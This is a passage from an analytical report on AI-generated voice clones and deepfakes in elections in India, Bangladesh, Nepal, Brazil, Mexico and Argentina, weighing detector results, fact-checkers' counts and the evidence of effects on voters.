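| Sule to Mehta | Deepfake-o-meter: five scores from 77.7% to 100% likely AI. TrueMedia: substantial evidence of manipulation. Hive: high likelihood of AI. Hiya: 3% match with live human markers. | Unnatural pauses, flat delivery, differences from Sule's interviews |
| Mehta to Gupta | TrueMedia and Hive as above. Hiya: 14% match. | No natural pauses between sentences |
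| Gupta to Mehta | TrueMedia and Hive as above. Hiya: 4% match. | Odd pronunciation of Indian names, wrong accent |
| Patole to Gupta | Little evidence of manipulation | Voice and accent unlike Patole's |

The fact-checkers disagreed about the Patole clip. Newschecker's *As Maharashtra Witnesses Political Row Over ‘Bitcoin Exposé’, Here’s What We Found* (2024) called the result inconclusive. Baruah thought all the clips were likely AI-generated, and for Patole's relied on the comparison with his interviews. BOOM wrote in one place that at least three clips were AI-generated and in another that all the voice notes were. Newschecker's verdict is the soundest. BOOM puts the clip at five seconds, too short for the tools to judge reliably, and the unit added that the tools had too little training in Marathi, so the low score doesn't show whether the clip is real or AI-generated.

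The three articles that agree on the other three clips are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because all three outlets belong to the alliance that runs the unit and reported the unit's tests. BOOM also ran TrueMedia itself and got the same pattern. Still, different companies and laboratories built the detectors, and their results on the Sule clip all point the same way.

Ajit Pawar, the state's deputy chief minister, said he recognised the voices. He knew how both people spoke because he is Sule's cousin and Patole's former colleague, but his party was fighting the election in alliance with the BJP. Sule and Patole also had obvious reasons to deny everything. The dispute over recordings of the Tamil Nadu minister Palanivel Thiaga Rajan suggests that denials have misled people in India before. The tests are better evidence than these statements. They make it very likely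 that software produced the Sule clip and both Mehta–Gupta clips. The voice in the Patole clip is probably not his, but nobody has shown how the clip was made. Neither the tests nor the statements establish whether anyone misused the bitcoin, which investigators would have to determine from financial records.

### Bangladesh, 2024 and 2026

False reports of candidates withdrawing spread during both of Bangladesh's recent elections. Around the vote of 7 January 2024, videos appeared to show two independent candidates, Beauty Begum and Abdullah Nahid Nigar, stepping down and supporting someone else. *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Aman's report for the research group Dismislab, says the makers animated still photographs and added a computer-generated voice. The wording was nearly the same in both videos, and the two Facebook pages that spread them were created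 on the same day, which suggests a single operation.

The Nigar video appeared on polling day. In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso found that the lips did not match the words and that the photograph came from Nigar's Facebook profile. Nigar was also posting pictures of herself visiting polling centres. The video was certainly false, and the moving face is good evidence of AI. The voice did not resemble hers at all, so it barely counts as a clone, but commenters still wrote "Good news" underneath. Nigar won her seat and Begum lost hers.

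AI-generated content was rare in that campaign. Diya's *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms* put deepfakes at under 2% of false and misleading content, and cheapfakes at nearly half. AI-generated content was more common by the election of 12 February 2026. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* counted 528 election-related falsehoods between 11 December and 20 February, about 12% of them AI-generated or AI-altered. Rumor Scanner's *From Announcement to Campaign Trail* counted 545 up to 9 February, including 77 AI deepfakes (14%). The fact-checking organisation FactWatch classed 16% of its 94 cases as AI-generated, according to the Dhaka Tribune.

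These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Raso pooled fact-checks from nine organisations, including Rumor Scanner and FactWatch, but reported a smaller total than Rumor Scanner alone, most likely because Raso removed duplicates and counted only claims that referred directly to the election. The rise since 2024 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 2026 counts include AI images and Diya's deepfake figure may not.

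Hardly any of this AI content was audio alone. In Raso's data, nearly seven in ten AI cases were video and about 24% were images, leaving roughly four cases of any other kind. The counts don't show how many videos contained a cloned voice. Many had synthetic speech that did not imitate a specific person. Islam reported that Dismislab had logged over 800 AI-generated videos in the first half of January, some with invented voters explaining their choice.

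False claims that candidates had withdrawn also reappeared. Around polling day, AI videos portrayed at least two independents, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur and Samiran Dewan, as withdrawing. After Angur denied the claim in several Facebook videos, a post claimed that his rival had withdrawn in his favour, according to Rahman's *Night of rumours*. Most such rumours did not use synthetic voices. Forgers put the logos of real newspapers on fake photocards, the graphics that news outlets post with a headline or quotation. In the 48 hours before voting, when the law bans campaigning, fact-checkers recorded 95 election-related falsehoods. Only 11 AI cases fell in that period, even counting political claims unrelated to the election.

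Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) concludes that AI "overhauled the political battlefield". It bases this on 72 AI cases, of which 28% were false quotations, typically on photocards. Anyone with an image editor could have made those without AI. Rumor Scanner counted 285 photocards, compared with 77 AI deepfakes.

### Nepal and the elections still to come

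The best-known Nepali recording predates the campaign that made it famous. In it, Swarnim Wagle, vice-president of the Rastriya Swatantra Party, seems to discuss border issues privately with Modi. According to the Nepali Times, the clip reached 1.5 million views and spread through family groups on the messaging app Viber. Khabarhub's *Swarnim Wagle to file complaint with cyber bureau over deepfake video* (2025) dates his police complaint to 3 September 2025. Nepal scheduled its 5 March 2026 election only after protests brought down the government the following week, so whoever made the clip could not have had that vote in mind.

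The fact-checker Hikmat Acharya told Gahatraj (2026) that the clip's makers had deliberately used Hindi and English because AI tools were still poor in Nepali. This is plausible, though a conversation with an Indian prime minister would be in one of those languages anyway. The evidence that AI made this well-known clip is limited. The Nepali Times treats Wagle's complaint as confirmation, but a police spokesman told Setopati only that Wagle had reported a video with a voice that was not his, and that officers were investigating. The clip is probably false, but none of these accounts includes a test result.

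AI-generated audio was scarce during the campaign itself. Monitors for UNDP's *Use of Online Platforms in the Election of the House of Representatives* (2026) identified 120 posts with AI-made or AI-altered content. Of these, 103 were videos and 12% were images, so only two or three were audio or text. The monitors worked from public platforms and would have missed a clip shared only on Viber. They also found a rally video dubbed with unrelated audio that called a party's supporters "sheep", an edit that required no AI.

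Center for Media Research – Nepal's *Misinformation During Nepal’s 2026 Elections* likewise found AI less common than simple editing among 102 fact-checked cases. One of its examples is real footage of Modi with AI-generated remarks about Nepal, the same method used in Pakistan two years earlier. Fact-checkers told the centre they had no adequate tool for edited audio, so a low count of audio cases may partly reflect what they could check.

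Evidence from recent Indian state elections concerns video more than audio. In March 2026, police in Kerala opened a case against X and one of its users over an AI-generated video of Modi and the Election Commission, according to OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026). Global Voices only predicts that Sri Lanka will face campaigns like Bangladesh's. Seven Indian states vote in 2027. In *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026), unnamed officials say they expect mass broadcasts of cloned voices to rural phones, but they cite no such recording from an earlier election.

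## What happened in Latin American elections?

Two days before Brazil's presidential runoff of 25 October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to delete an audio message that accused poll workers of fraud. Several news outlets called the recording false. No evidence supported the accusation, but nobody has shown that AI produced the voice or that the politician named as the speaker did not say those words.

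### The poll-worker message

The message is in Portuguese and lasts 1 minute 39 seconds. In it Gustavo Gayer, a federal deputy who had just won a Senate seat, says that poll workers are casting votes for people who stayed at home, especially in the Northeast, to help President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. He urges supporters to act as monitors at polling stations and stop them. *TSE manda remover áudio de Gayer sobre mesários* (Abrão, 2026) reports that the message went out on the morning of Friday 23 October, less than 48 hours before the runoff. It appeared on Tropa do Flávio ("Flávio's Troop"), the WhatsApp channel of Lula's opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who is from Gayer's party. People had shared it about 25,000 times by that evening, when *TSE manda retirar áudio falso sobre mesários de canal de Flávio* (Girotto, 2026) reported the judge's order to remove it.

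Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the inspector-general at Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), gave Meta, which owns WhatsApp, two hours to remove a misleading audio message about poll workers' votes, according to Maia (2026), in *Cueva manda retirar áudio enganoso sobre voto de mesários*. Meta faced a fine of R$100,000 for every hour of delay, and each new post repeating the message's accusation would bring another R$100,000 fine. Lula's coalition had asked for the whole channel to be taken down, but Cueva refused because that would also have silenced lawful criticism and debate. He warned that he might reconsider if it happened again. He also sent an urgent notice to the court's president so that the TSE could protect poll workers on election day.

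The press disagreed about what was wrong with the recording. The summary at the top of Terra's *TSE determina retirada de áudio de Gayer sobre mesários* (2026) calls it a "false recording", but the article below says only that the audio is "attributed" to Gayer. Girotto's headline also uses "false", while Maia's uses "misleading". Abrão and *Cueva manda Meta excluir áudio do ‘Tropa do Flávio’* (Borges, 2026) both treat Gayer as the speaker without reservation. Neither Abrão nor Terra mentions AI, a detector or a comparison of voices.

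Cueva's reasoning suggests that "false" referred to the accusation. He accepted that calling for party monitors is legitimate, but objected to accusing poll workers in general of fraud without concrete evidence. The electoral authorities had denied the same rumour two months earlier. TSE's *Viralizou* (2026) explains that the steps for identifying voters, releasing the machine to them and recording their attendance prevent one person from voting in another's place. The TSE is defending its own system, so it is not a neutral source, but Gayer offered no evidence for it to rebut.

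The message therefore made an unsupported claim, probably in a real voice. It differs from the Atiku clip in Nigeria and the boycott clip in Pakistan, where people disputed whether the politician had spoken at all. An AI-audio detector would not have helped, as with Mahama's trimmed speech in Ghana. The court could act within a day partly because its order did not depend on how the recording was made. Ruling that the voice was synthetic would have required forensic work, and only one full day remained before the vote. It also helped that the channel was public, because Lula's lawyers could find the message within hours.

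In an older Brazilian case, Congresso em Foco reported that posts had falsely attributed the voice in a clip to Mauro Paulino, a former director of the polling institute Datafolha. The man in the clip says that opinion polls are manipulated and that there is a plan to rig the voting machines. The TSE judge Cármen Lúcia ordered the clip's removal on 17 September 2022, during that year's presidential campaign. This kind of false attribution requires no voice cloning or editing.

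### A leak from an unnamed coordinator

A second Portuguese recording from the 2026 runoff campaign hurt the other side. Accounts supporting Lula's party posted it on 19 October, six days before the vote. In it, a man presented as a coordinator of Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign says the candidate promised at a private meeting to "privatise everything", including the oil company Petrobras, to cut the family benefit Bolsa Família, and to take away half of pensioners' income. He also mentions deals giving the United States access to Brazil's rare earths and niobium. The Instagram post had 298,000 likes and more than 60,000 comments.

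Projeto Comprova's *É falso áudio de suposto membro da equipe de Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) judged on 23 October that a recording of a supposed member of Flávio Bolsonaro's team was false. The speaker named one person at the meeting, the politician ACM Neto, who told Comprova that the meeting never happened, that he did not recognise the voice, and that he had never heard Bolsonaro say such things. Neither Bolsonaro's campaign nor the person who posted the clip answered Comprova's questions.

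Comprova also compared the clip with Bolsonaro's public statements. On 14 October he had said he would keep Bolsa Família for those who need it, and on 8 October he had promised pensioners increases above inflation. These promises are weak evidence against the clip and do not rule out a real leak, because a candidate may say in private what he denies in public. Some of the clip also fits Bolsonaro's record. He had told business leaders in February that "we will privatise 95%", and he wanted to sell the postal service.

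ACM Neto's denial is stronger evidence because it concerns a specific meeting he supposedly attended. Still, he is a politician with reasons to deny it, and other people could have been in the room. Comprova also points out that the supposed mineral deals would make sense only if Bolsonaro had already won, an argument that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Together, this evidence makes the recording probably false, but it does not indicate whether AI was involved.

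The usual comparison of voices is little help here because the speaker is unnamed, so there are no genuine samples to compare with the clip. Even a voice shown to be human could belong to an actor reading a script or a real campaign worker making things up. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) describes a list of "prohibited voices" of candidates and electoral authorities, planned under an agreement between the court and ElevenLabs. That list could not have stopped anyone from generating an unknown man's voice.

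### Invented voters and an absent ex-president

The clearest use of AI in the campaign was in video. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, found AI-generated videos of "voters" announcing their choice for president. The videos had 7.4 million views on TikTok by 24 August, about six weeks before the first round. In one, a reporter stops several young people. All of them choose Lula, and some talk about their humble origins. In another, an elderly woman says she will vote for Flávio Bolsonaro because Brazil needs real renewal.

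These people speak with synthetic voices that are not cloned from anyone, so fact-checkers cannot use the simplest check for a fake politician, which is to ask the person concerned. Instead, they have to show that the voter does not exist, using faults in the picture or the account's other videos. Researchers in Bangladesh had found the same kind of invented voter at the start of the year. The 7.4 million figure counts views, presumably including repeat views by the same people, and does not show how many viewers thought the interviews were real.

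The videos show no real person, so they are not deepfakes in the usual sense, but Brazilian electoral rules use the word more broadly. The TSE defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). This difference can affect what Brazilian counts include. Rondônia Dinâmica's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa found 554 deepfake videos and images in the first-round campaign, but it describes deepfakes as showing real people.

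Flávio Bolsonaro's party also used the technology openly. On 25 July its national convention played a message in which an AI version of his father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsed Flávio's candidacy. Imran Khan's party had done much the same in Pakistan. In Brazil, though, the court bans deepfakes for or against a candidate even with the person's consent, so the former president's approval would not have made the message lawful during the campaign.

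### Manaus, and the local elections of 2024

Brazil's best-known earlier case concerns David Almeida, the mayor of Manaus, the largest city in the Amazon. In December 2023, ten months before the municipal elections, a recording spread on WhatsApp of a voice resembling his insulting the city's teachers. Almeida said it was fake, and the Federal Police opened an inquiry into whether someone had used AI to make it.

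Unlike fact-checkers, police can seize phones and computers, and the project file from a cloning tool would be far better evidence than a detector's score. But opening an inquiry shows only that the complaint deserved investigation. Together, the denial and the inquiry give reason to suspect a clone, but neither proves it. An insult is harder to disprove from its content than the Ghanaian rigging clip was, so the argument had to be about whether the voice was real.

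The TSE first regulated AI in campaign material on 27 February 2024, two months after the recording appeared. According to a technical note from IDP, a university in Brasília, those rules require labels on AI-generated campaign content.

Far fewer similar cases appeared in 2024 than people had expected. *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, examined the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found deepfakes, manipulated audio and campaign chatbots, but only in "isolated, limited uses". Some of the worst material was sexual imagery of women candidates rather than faked speech.

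Their explanation is that content may be the least important part of a disinformation campaign, and that the ability to spread it and a community that wants to believe it matter more. The poll-worker message of 2026 fits this well. It came from a senator-elect on a presidential candidate's own channel, with a request to pass it on, and it repeated a rumour already in circulation, so a cloned voice would have added little. The argument is less convincing for the recording of the unnamed coordinator, which gained 298,000 likes without any known politician's voice behind it, although the accounts posting it also had a ready audience.

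### Mexico

In November 2023, Mexico's governing party, Morena, was choosing its candidate for Mexico City's head of government. A recording circulated in which a voice resembling that of Martí Batres, who then held the office, seemed to discuss helping Clara Brugada win the nomination over Omar García Harfuch. Batres said that AI had produced the recording.

Neither his denial nor the outcome shows whether the recording is real. Brugada became the candidate although García Harfuch had done better in the party's polls, but Morena had to nominate enough women across the country's races, which explains her selection without a plot. The recording remains disputed and its origin unknown. Leaked recordings in Honduras and Argentina caused similar arguments in 2025.

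Mexico's 2024 presidential campaign produced a clearer case in video. In January, Claudia Sheinbaum, who went on to win, warned the public about a fake clip in which she appeared to recommend an investment scheme. The clip showed her face and imitated her voice in Spanish, and both were probably made with AI. Its makers seem to have wanted people's savings rather than their votes, but a count of political deepfakes would still include it.

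### Argentina

Before the first round of Argentina's presidential election in October 2023, recordings appeared that were supposedly of Carlos Melconian, the economist whom the candidate Patricia Bullrich had chosen as her future economy minister. People argued over whether the recordings were genuine, edited or synthetic.

There is much less doubt about a video from Buenos Aires. On 17 May 2025, the evening before the city's legislative election, accounts on X posted a clip of former president Mauricio Macri. He seemed to announce in Spanish that his party, PRO, was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. Campaigning had already closed. Macri denounced the video as a fake, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered its removal that night.

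The video was certainly false, because PRO had not withdrawn anyone and Lospennato was on the ballot the next morning. This could be checked without the original footage or a detector. The moving face and matching voice make AI by far the most likely method. False withdrawal announcements had already appeared in Pakistan and Bangladesh. They suit the last hours of a campaign because the claim is simple, voters can act on it at once, and a correction that arrives a day later is useless. They are also among the easiest false claims to refute, if the party can reach the same voters before they vote.

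### Two well-resourced languages and many others

All these recordings are in Spanish or Portuguese, which have far more recorded and transcribed speech available than Hausa, Nepali or most other languages of Africa and South Asia. Both are also among the few languages Qwen3-TTS covers. Plentiful data makes convincing clones easier to produce, but also gives detector developers more to train on.

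So far the second advantage has made little visible difference, because the verdicts on the poll-worker message, the coordinator's "leak" and the Macri video all rested on other evidence. The disputes over Batres and Melconian, where voice analysis would have mattered most, were also in Spanish. Becker Castellaro and colleagues point out that even Spanish speakers get weaker tools than English speakers, because developers often train AI models on text machine-translated from English. They are discussing language models, but the same problem would affect fact-checkers who use chatbots to transcribe or search recordings.

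Developers have little recorded speech in Indigenous languages such as Quechua, which millions of people speak in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, and Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay. A forger may therefore struggle to make a good voice clone in Quechua, but could still splice a real radio interview or pass off someone else's voice as a mayor's. A fact-checker in Lima who does not speak Quechua would have to find someone who does before checking the recording.

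## How common is synthetic audio among false election claims?

During India's 2024 general election, voice clones made up 75% of the AI-generated claims that the fact-checking site BOOM examined, but only 3.5% of all its election fact-checks. Much of the disagreement about how common synthetic audio is comes from which claims are counted. Trackers that collect only deepfakes find AI audio in most of their cases, whereas fact-checkers who cover every kind of false election claim find it in a few percent at most.

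### Counting incidents

*Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries over about a year from September 2023. AI-generated audio appears in 69% of them, video in 55% and images in 20%. The audio figure includes videos with a synthetic soundtrack. Since 44% of the cases combine media, chiefly audio and video, as few as 25%, or about 33 recordings worldwide, could be audio alone.

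Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, also found that election campaigns used audio deepfakes more than image or video deepfakes. The two findings are not fully independent, because GMF takes some of its cases from Check Point.

GMF's *Spitting Images* describes how its staff compiled the 133 cases. They follow Google news alerts for countries holding national elections, and add cases from other databases and from the public. A deepfake qualifies if international media or fact-checkers have covered it. If only a small or local outlet has reported it, GMF looks for a second source. Several deepfakes that push the same story at about the same time count as one case. The 133 cases are therefore well-publicised episodes, but some deceived nobody, because the list also includes open campaign promotion and images that few people would believe.

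The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, counted any reported political use of generative AI, including written posts and voter targeting. Its database has 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and IPIE (2025) reports that 80% of those countries had at least one. GMF found a significant deepfake campaign in only 39% of elections, mostly because it used a narrower definition. The panel classed 69% of incidents as harmful, based on how the reports portrayed them. This figure is unrelated to GMF's 69% for audio.

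The newest of these tallies comes from Surfshark, which sells privacy software. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company found 235 incidents in the news media of 46 countries since 2020. The United States had 87 of them (37%), and India had 19. Surfshark adds that the 46 countries have 4.2 billion inhabitants, though most of them may never have come across a deepfake.

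### Countries with few reporters

Gibson's regional figures include few incidents from most of the places where verification capacity is low. Of the 235 incidents, 38 were in Europe and four in Oceania. India, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia together had 55, or 80% of the Asian total, so Asia had about 69. Subtracting these and the US cases leaves about 37 incidents for Africa, Latin America, Canada and everywhere else over more than six years. In Brazil alone, Lupa found 554 deepfakes in 40 days of the 2026 campaign.

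Surfshark counts "campaigns" and Lupa counts posts, which explains part of this difference. The rest probably arises because a clip has to go through several steps to reach an international list. Someone has to send it to a journalist or fact-checker, who has to publish something about it, usually online. Then a researcher abroad has to find the article, which is much more likely if it is in English. GMF focuses on English-language media, with selected examples in other languages for countries that attract little international coverage. Its second-source rule keeps out some errors, but it can also exclude clips from a district with one radio station and no newspaper.

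Press reports can also inflate the count. Nigerian journalists called the Atiku recording a deepfake although the evidence pointed to splicing, and a tracker that relies on such articles may list a doctored recording as AI. GMF notes when the use of AI is contested and deletes a case if the recording proves authentic. Proving that a false recording was made without AI is much harder, so recordings wrongly attributed to AI are more likely to stay on the list.

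Editors' interest also changes over time. Comprehensive figures for 2025 are unavailable because news coverage declined, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations. Surfshark recorded between 52 and 74 campaigns a year from 2024 onward, which looks like a plateau. But the annual number of fact-checks about AI rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025 in a Lupa study of 1,294 such articles from around the world, on elections and other subjects (Ferreira 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*). A flat press count is therefore poor evidence that deepfakes have stopped spreading.

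Lupa's worldwide study is also skewed by language. It used Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for published fact-checks, and 57% of the articles were in English (427), Spanish (198) or Portuguese (111). Even Portuguese seems badly undercounted, because Lupa's own staff dealt with 159 AI cases in 2025 alone. The tool is likely to miss an even larger share in languages such as Hausa or Nepali, in which far fewer fact-checkers publish.

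The way a tracker counts incidents also affects which channels seem important. Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) found messaging apps in 32% of incidents and WhatsApp in 29%. In the 2026 edition, messaging apps had a smaller share than news and broadcast media, which had 11%. The drop probably reflects a change in counting, since people are unlikely to have abandoned WhatsApp in 15 months. The 2025 edition counted only the latest affected election in each country, so the United States had no more weight than Nigeria, but in the 2026 edition more than a third of incidents were American. The 2025 figure is therefore the better guide to Africa, South Asia and Latin America, though it still depends on what reporters noticed.

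### What share of checked claims?

Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that VigIA, Lupa's monitoring project in Brazil, examined 920 election posts that used AI and classed 554 of them (60%) as deepfakes. That percentage is a share of AI posts, not of all false election claims. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reports that only 371 of the 920 posts carried a notice that AI had produced or altered them, while the other 549, also about 60%, had none. Ordinary users posted a large part of the material, according to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo. Press accounts of the project give no separate figure for audio.

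The 920 posts do not show how much of Brazil's false election content used AI, because they exclude every falsehood made without it. An earlier Lupa count has a similar limitation. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that AI was used in 282 (90%) of 314 items collected between 16 and 26 August, but Lupa had gathered those items because they were suspicious. The most useful figure in that count is the 37 unlabelled items from the official accounts of candidates and parties, since it does not depend on guessing who was behind an anonymous post.

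Everything that fact-checkers publish is a better total to measure against, although they still choose which claims to check. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) gives figures from the fact-checker Lupa for all subjects, including scams. The Indian and Bangladeshi figures below cover only elections.

| Fact-checks | Share involving AI | Synthetic audio |
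|---|---|---|
| BOOM, India, March–May 2024 | 12 of 258 (4.7%) | 9 voice clones (3.5%) |
| Lupa, Brazil, 2024, all subjects | 39 cases (4.6%) | No separate figure |
| Lupa, Brazil, 2025, all subjects | 159 cases (25%) | No separate figure |
| Raso, Bangladesh, December 2025–February 2026 | About 12% of 528 | About 4 at most without video or images (under 1%) |
| Rumor Scanner, Bangladesh, up to 9 February 2026 | 77 of 545 (14%) | No separate figure |

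The share involving AI has clearly risen, and probably by more than any change in fact-checkers' habits could explain. Lupa's AI cases quadrupled while its total number of checks, estimated from its percentages, fell from roughly 850 to 640. Still, fact-checkers choose what to examine, so their published work may overstate the AI share. An AI video of a president attracts attention and makes a good article, while another false caption on an old photograph may not seem worth the time.

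Synthetic audio on its own is a much smaller category. The Bangladeshi figure differs so much from GMF's 69% because it leaves out cloned voices inside videos, while GMF's includes them. These checks suggest that audio-only synthetic clips make up from under 1% to a few percent of the false election claims that fact-checkers examine. Adding videos with a cloned voice would raise the share, but only BOOM's figures indicate how much, and nine cases are too few for a firm estimate.

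The total number of false election claims could also be much larger than any fact-checker's archive. Van Damme (2025) concludes in the CIVICUS report that cheapfakes were still more common than deepfakes in parts of the Global South. Politicians also make false claims in their own voices. According to O Popular, Lupa found that only 34% of the politicians' statements checked over five Brazilian election cycles were completely true, and that omissions and selective cuts were becoming more frequent. If every misleading sentence in a campaign speech counts as a false claim, synthetic audio's share of the total is tiny.

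### Viral messages on WhatsApp

Researchers can avoid relying on the claims fact-checkers select by asking WhatsApp users to donate their messages. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella did this with about 400 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, collecting more than a million items from over 1,000 groups. Annotators examined about 2,000 of these that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, meaning they had passed through a chain of at least five forwards. They found fewer than a dozen items made with generative AI, or under 0.6%. Most were images or videos, such as pictures of a supposed new railway station.

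During the 2024 election Garimella told the news site Context that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. That is a share of everything people forwarded, including jokes and prayers, though it is often repeated as a share of misinformation. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough estimate of the AI-generated share of misinformation. It classed more than 25% of 604 viral messages from a village in Jharkhand, another Indian state, as misinformation. At that rate, 2,000 viral messages would contain at least 500 false ones, and a dozen AI items would be at most 2.4% of them. The true figure would be lower, because some of the AI items were inspirational or erotic and made no false claim.

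This calculation is crude. The Jharkhand messages came from 31 Hindu men, and Garimella's donors were also a convenience sample. The same study found much less misinformation in Colombia, at 10% of 610 viral messages, so it isn't safe to apply one country's rate to another. Annotators checking messages by hand will also notice a monk with impossible muscles more readily than a good clone of a politician's voice.

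Both figures describe 2023 and 2024, and cloning a voice has become much easier since then. A larger sample also dates from 2024. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, collected 5.5 million messages from 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh between April and September of that year, and 55,936 of them were viral. They analysed all the viral messages and a 5% sample of the others, 273,913 in total. Of these, 43.7% were text, 35.3% images and 21.0% videos. These categories cover the whole sample and do not include voice notes, so the largest study of election messages on Indian WhatsApp cannot show how many cloned voices its participants received.

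### Fifty clips, four percentages

Suppose monitors of a hypothetical election find 50 false audio clips made with voice cloning, 30 deepfake videos and images, 320 other pieces of AI content (such as invented voters and synthetic posters), and 5,600 false claims that involve no AI. For simplicity, assume that all the AI content is false and that a quarter of widely forwarded messages are false.

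| The 50 clips as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 80 | 62.5% |
| All AI content | 400 | 12.5% |
| All false claims | 6,000 | 0.8% |
| All widely forwarded messages | 24,000 | 0.2% |

Cloned audio can account for most deepfakes in an election and still make up less than 1% of false claims. These percentages can also move in the opposite direction from the number of clips. If the number of audio clips doubled to 100 at the next election, out of 200 deepfakes, audio's share of deepfakes would fall from 62.5% to 50%.

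All four percentages give each clip equal weight, so Pakistan's false Marwat video would count the same as the false Panjutha video, which had a far smaller audience. Weighting clips by views would help on public platforms, but WhatsApp doesn't publish view counts for forwarded voice notes. Even complete data on reach would not show whether hearing a recording changed anyone's vote.

### Recordings outside every count

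Voice notes are common enough that it matters when samples miss them. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) found that they were one of the three main types of media in the WhatsApp groups it sampled, alongside images and videos. Donated data reaches some private groups, but the tool that Garimella and colleagues used removed any group with fewer than six members, so it would miss a voice note sent between two cousins or within a family group of five. The researcher Sumitra Badrinathan told CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre for the study of India, that "we have close to no idea" what happens in private spaces when it asked her about the scale of misinformation in India.

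Local radio leaves a different gap in the evidence, because broadcasts are public but may not be recorded. If a station plays a disputed clip during a call-in show, researchers cannot find it later unless someone recorded the programme. Monitoring radio would mean recording many stations at once and paying people to listen in each language. Press-based trackers include broadcasts only when another outlet writes about them.

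Some recordings reach a fact-checker but are never counted, because the fact-checker can't tell whether they are synthetic and publishes nothing. A small newsroom has little reason to publish an inconclusive article about a recording of an obscure candidate in a language that no available detector handles well. Such clips are missing from indexes of fact-checks, whether they were synthetic or real. The five-second Patole clip from Maharashtra did get a published verdict of "inconclusive", because India's governing party had posted it and it was being argued about nationally.

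## Did any of these recordings change votes, turnout or trust?

No known study shows that a synthetic recording changed votes, turnout or trust in an election in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The closest evidence comes from Kenya, where Wack and Prochaska found that a fabricated clip lowered people's stated support for a politician (*Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, 2026). Most confident claims that a cloned voice changed an election's outcome concern Slovakia in 2023, where the evidence is also poor.

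### What a measured effect would require

To measure a recording's effect, researchers would have to know who heard it and compare those people with similar people who did not. They would also need data on an outcome such as vote choice, turnout or trust in the count, because views and shares only show how far a clip spread.

Asking people whether they heard a clip is unreliable, because some will "remember" one that never existed. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, corrected for this by asking about both real deepfakes and invented ones, then subtracting the second rate from the first. If 12% claimed to have heard a real clip and 9% an invented one, only about 3% probably heard the real one. Nobody is known to have done this for the Atiku recording, the Khan boycott clip or any other case in the three regions. Researchers have collected some data on circulation. Gondwe (2025),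 in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, analysed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups. Such data can show what members received, but not how they voted.

A fair comparison between people who heard a recording and people who didn't is just as hard to find. Members of a WhatsApp group hostile to Imran Khan's party may have been more likely to receive the boycott clip, but they were already unlikely to vote for the party. Election results don't show whether a recording changed votes either. In Ghana, recordings of both leading candidates insulting voters spread in the same week, so whichever of them won would have been the target of a recording. In Bangladesh, almost identical videos announced that two candidates had withdrawn, and one of them won while the other lost.

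### Views, impressions and comments

View counts are the most frequently quoted figures, although they are the weakest evidence that a recording had an effect. The disputed call between Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo, for example, drew millions of views only after Nigeria had voted.

Fact-checkers' impressions are more informative, though they are mostly about the effect of corrections. Dubawa wrote that debunking the Atiku and Obi recordings "did little to change the minds" of voters who already believed them. But nobody has proved the Obi call fake, so the voters who believed it may have been right. In Kenya's 2022 campaign, fact-checkers faced accusations of bias whichever claim they checked, according to The Standard's *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts*. These accounts are believable, but voters who reject a correction may have chosen a candidate long before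 they heard the clip.

Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing for WITNESS about Ghana, say that people release deceptive audio hours before elections to confuse voters and influence their decisions. The forgers may not achieve these aims. People also tend to overrate the effect of false news on others. Mudavadi and Zhang (2026), in *Others Are More Impacted by “Fake News”!*, surveyed 883 Kenyans and found that respondents thought fake news influenced other people more than it influenced them. Journalists and fact-checkers may well share this bias.

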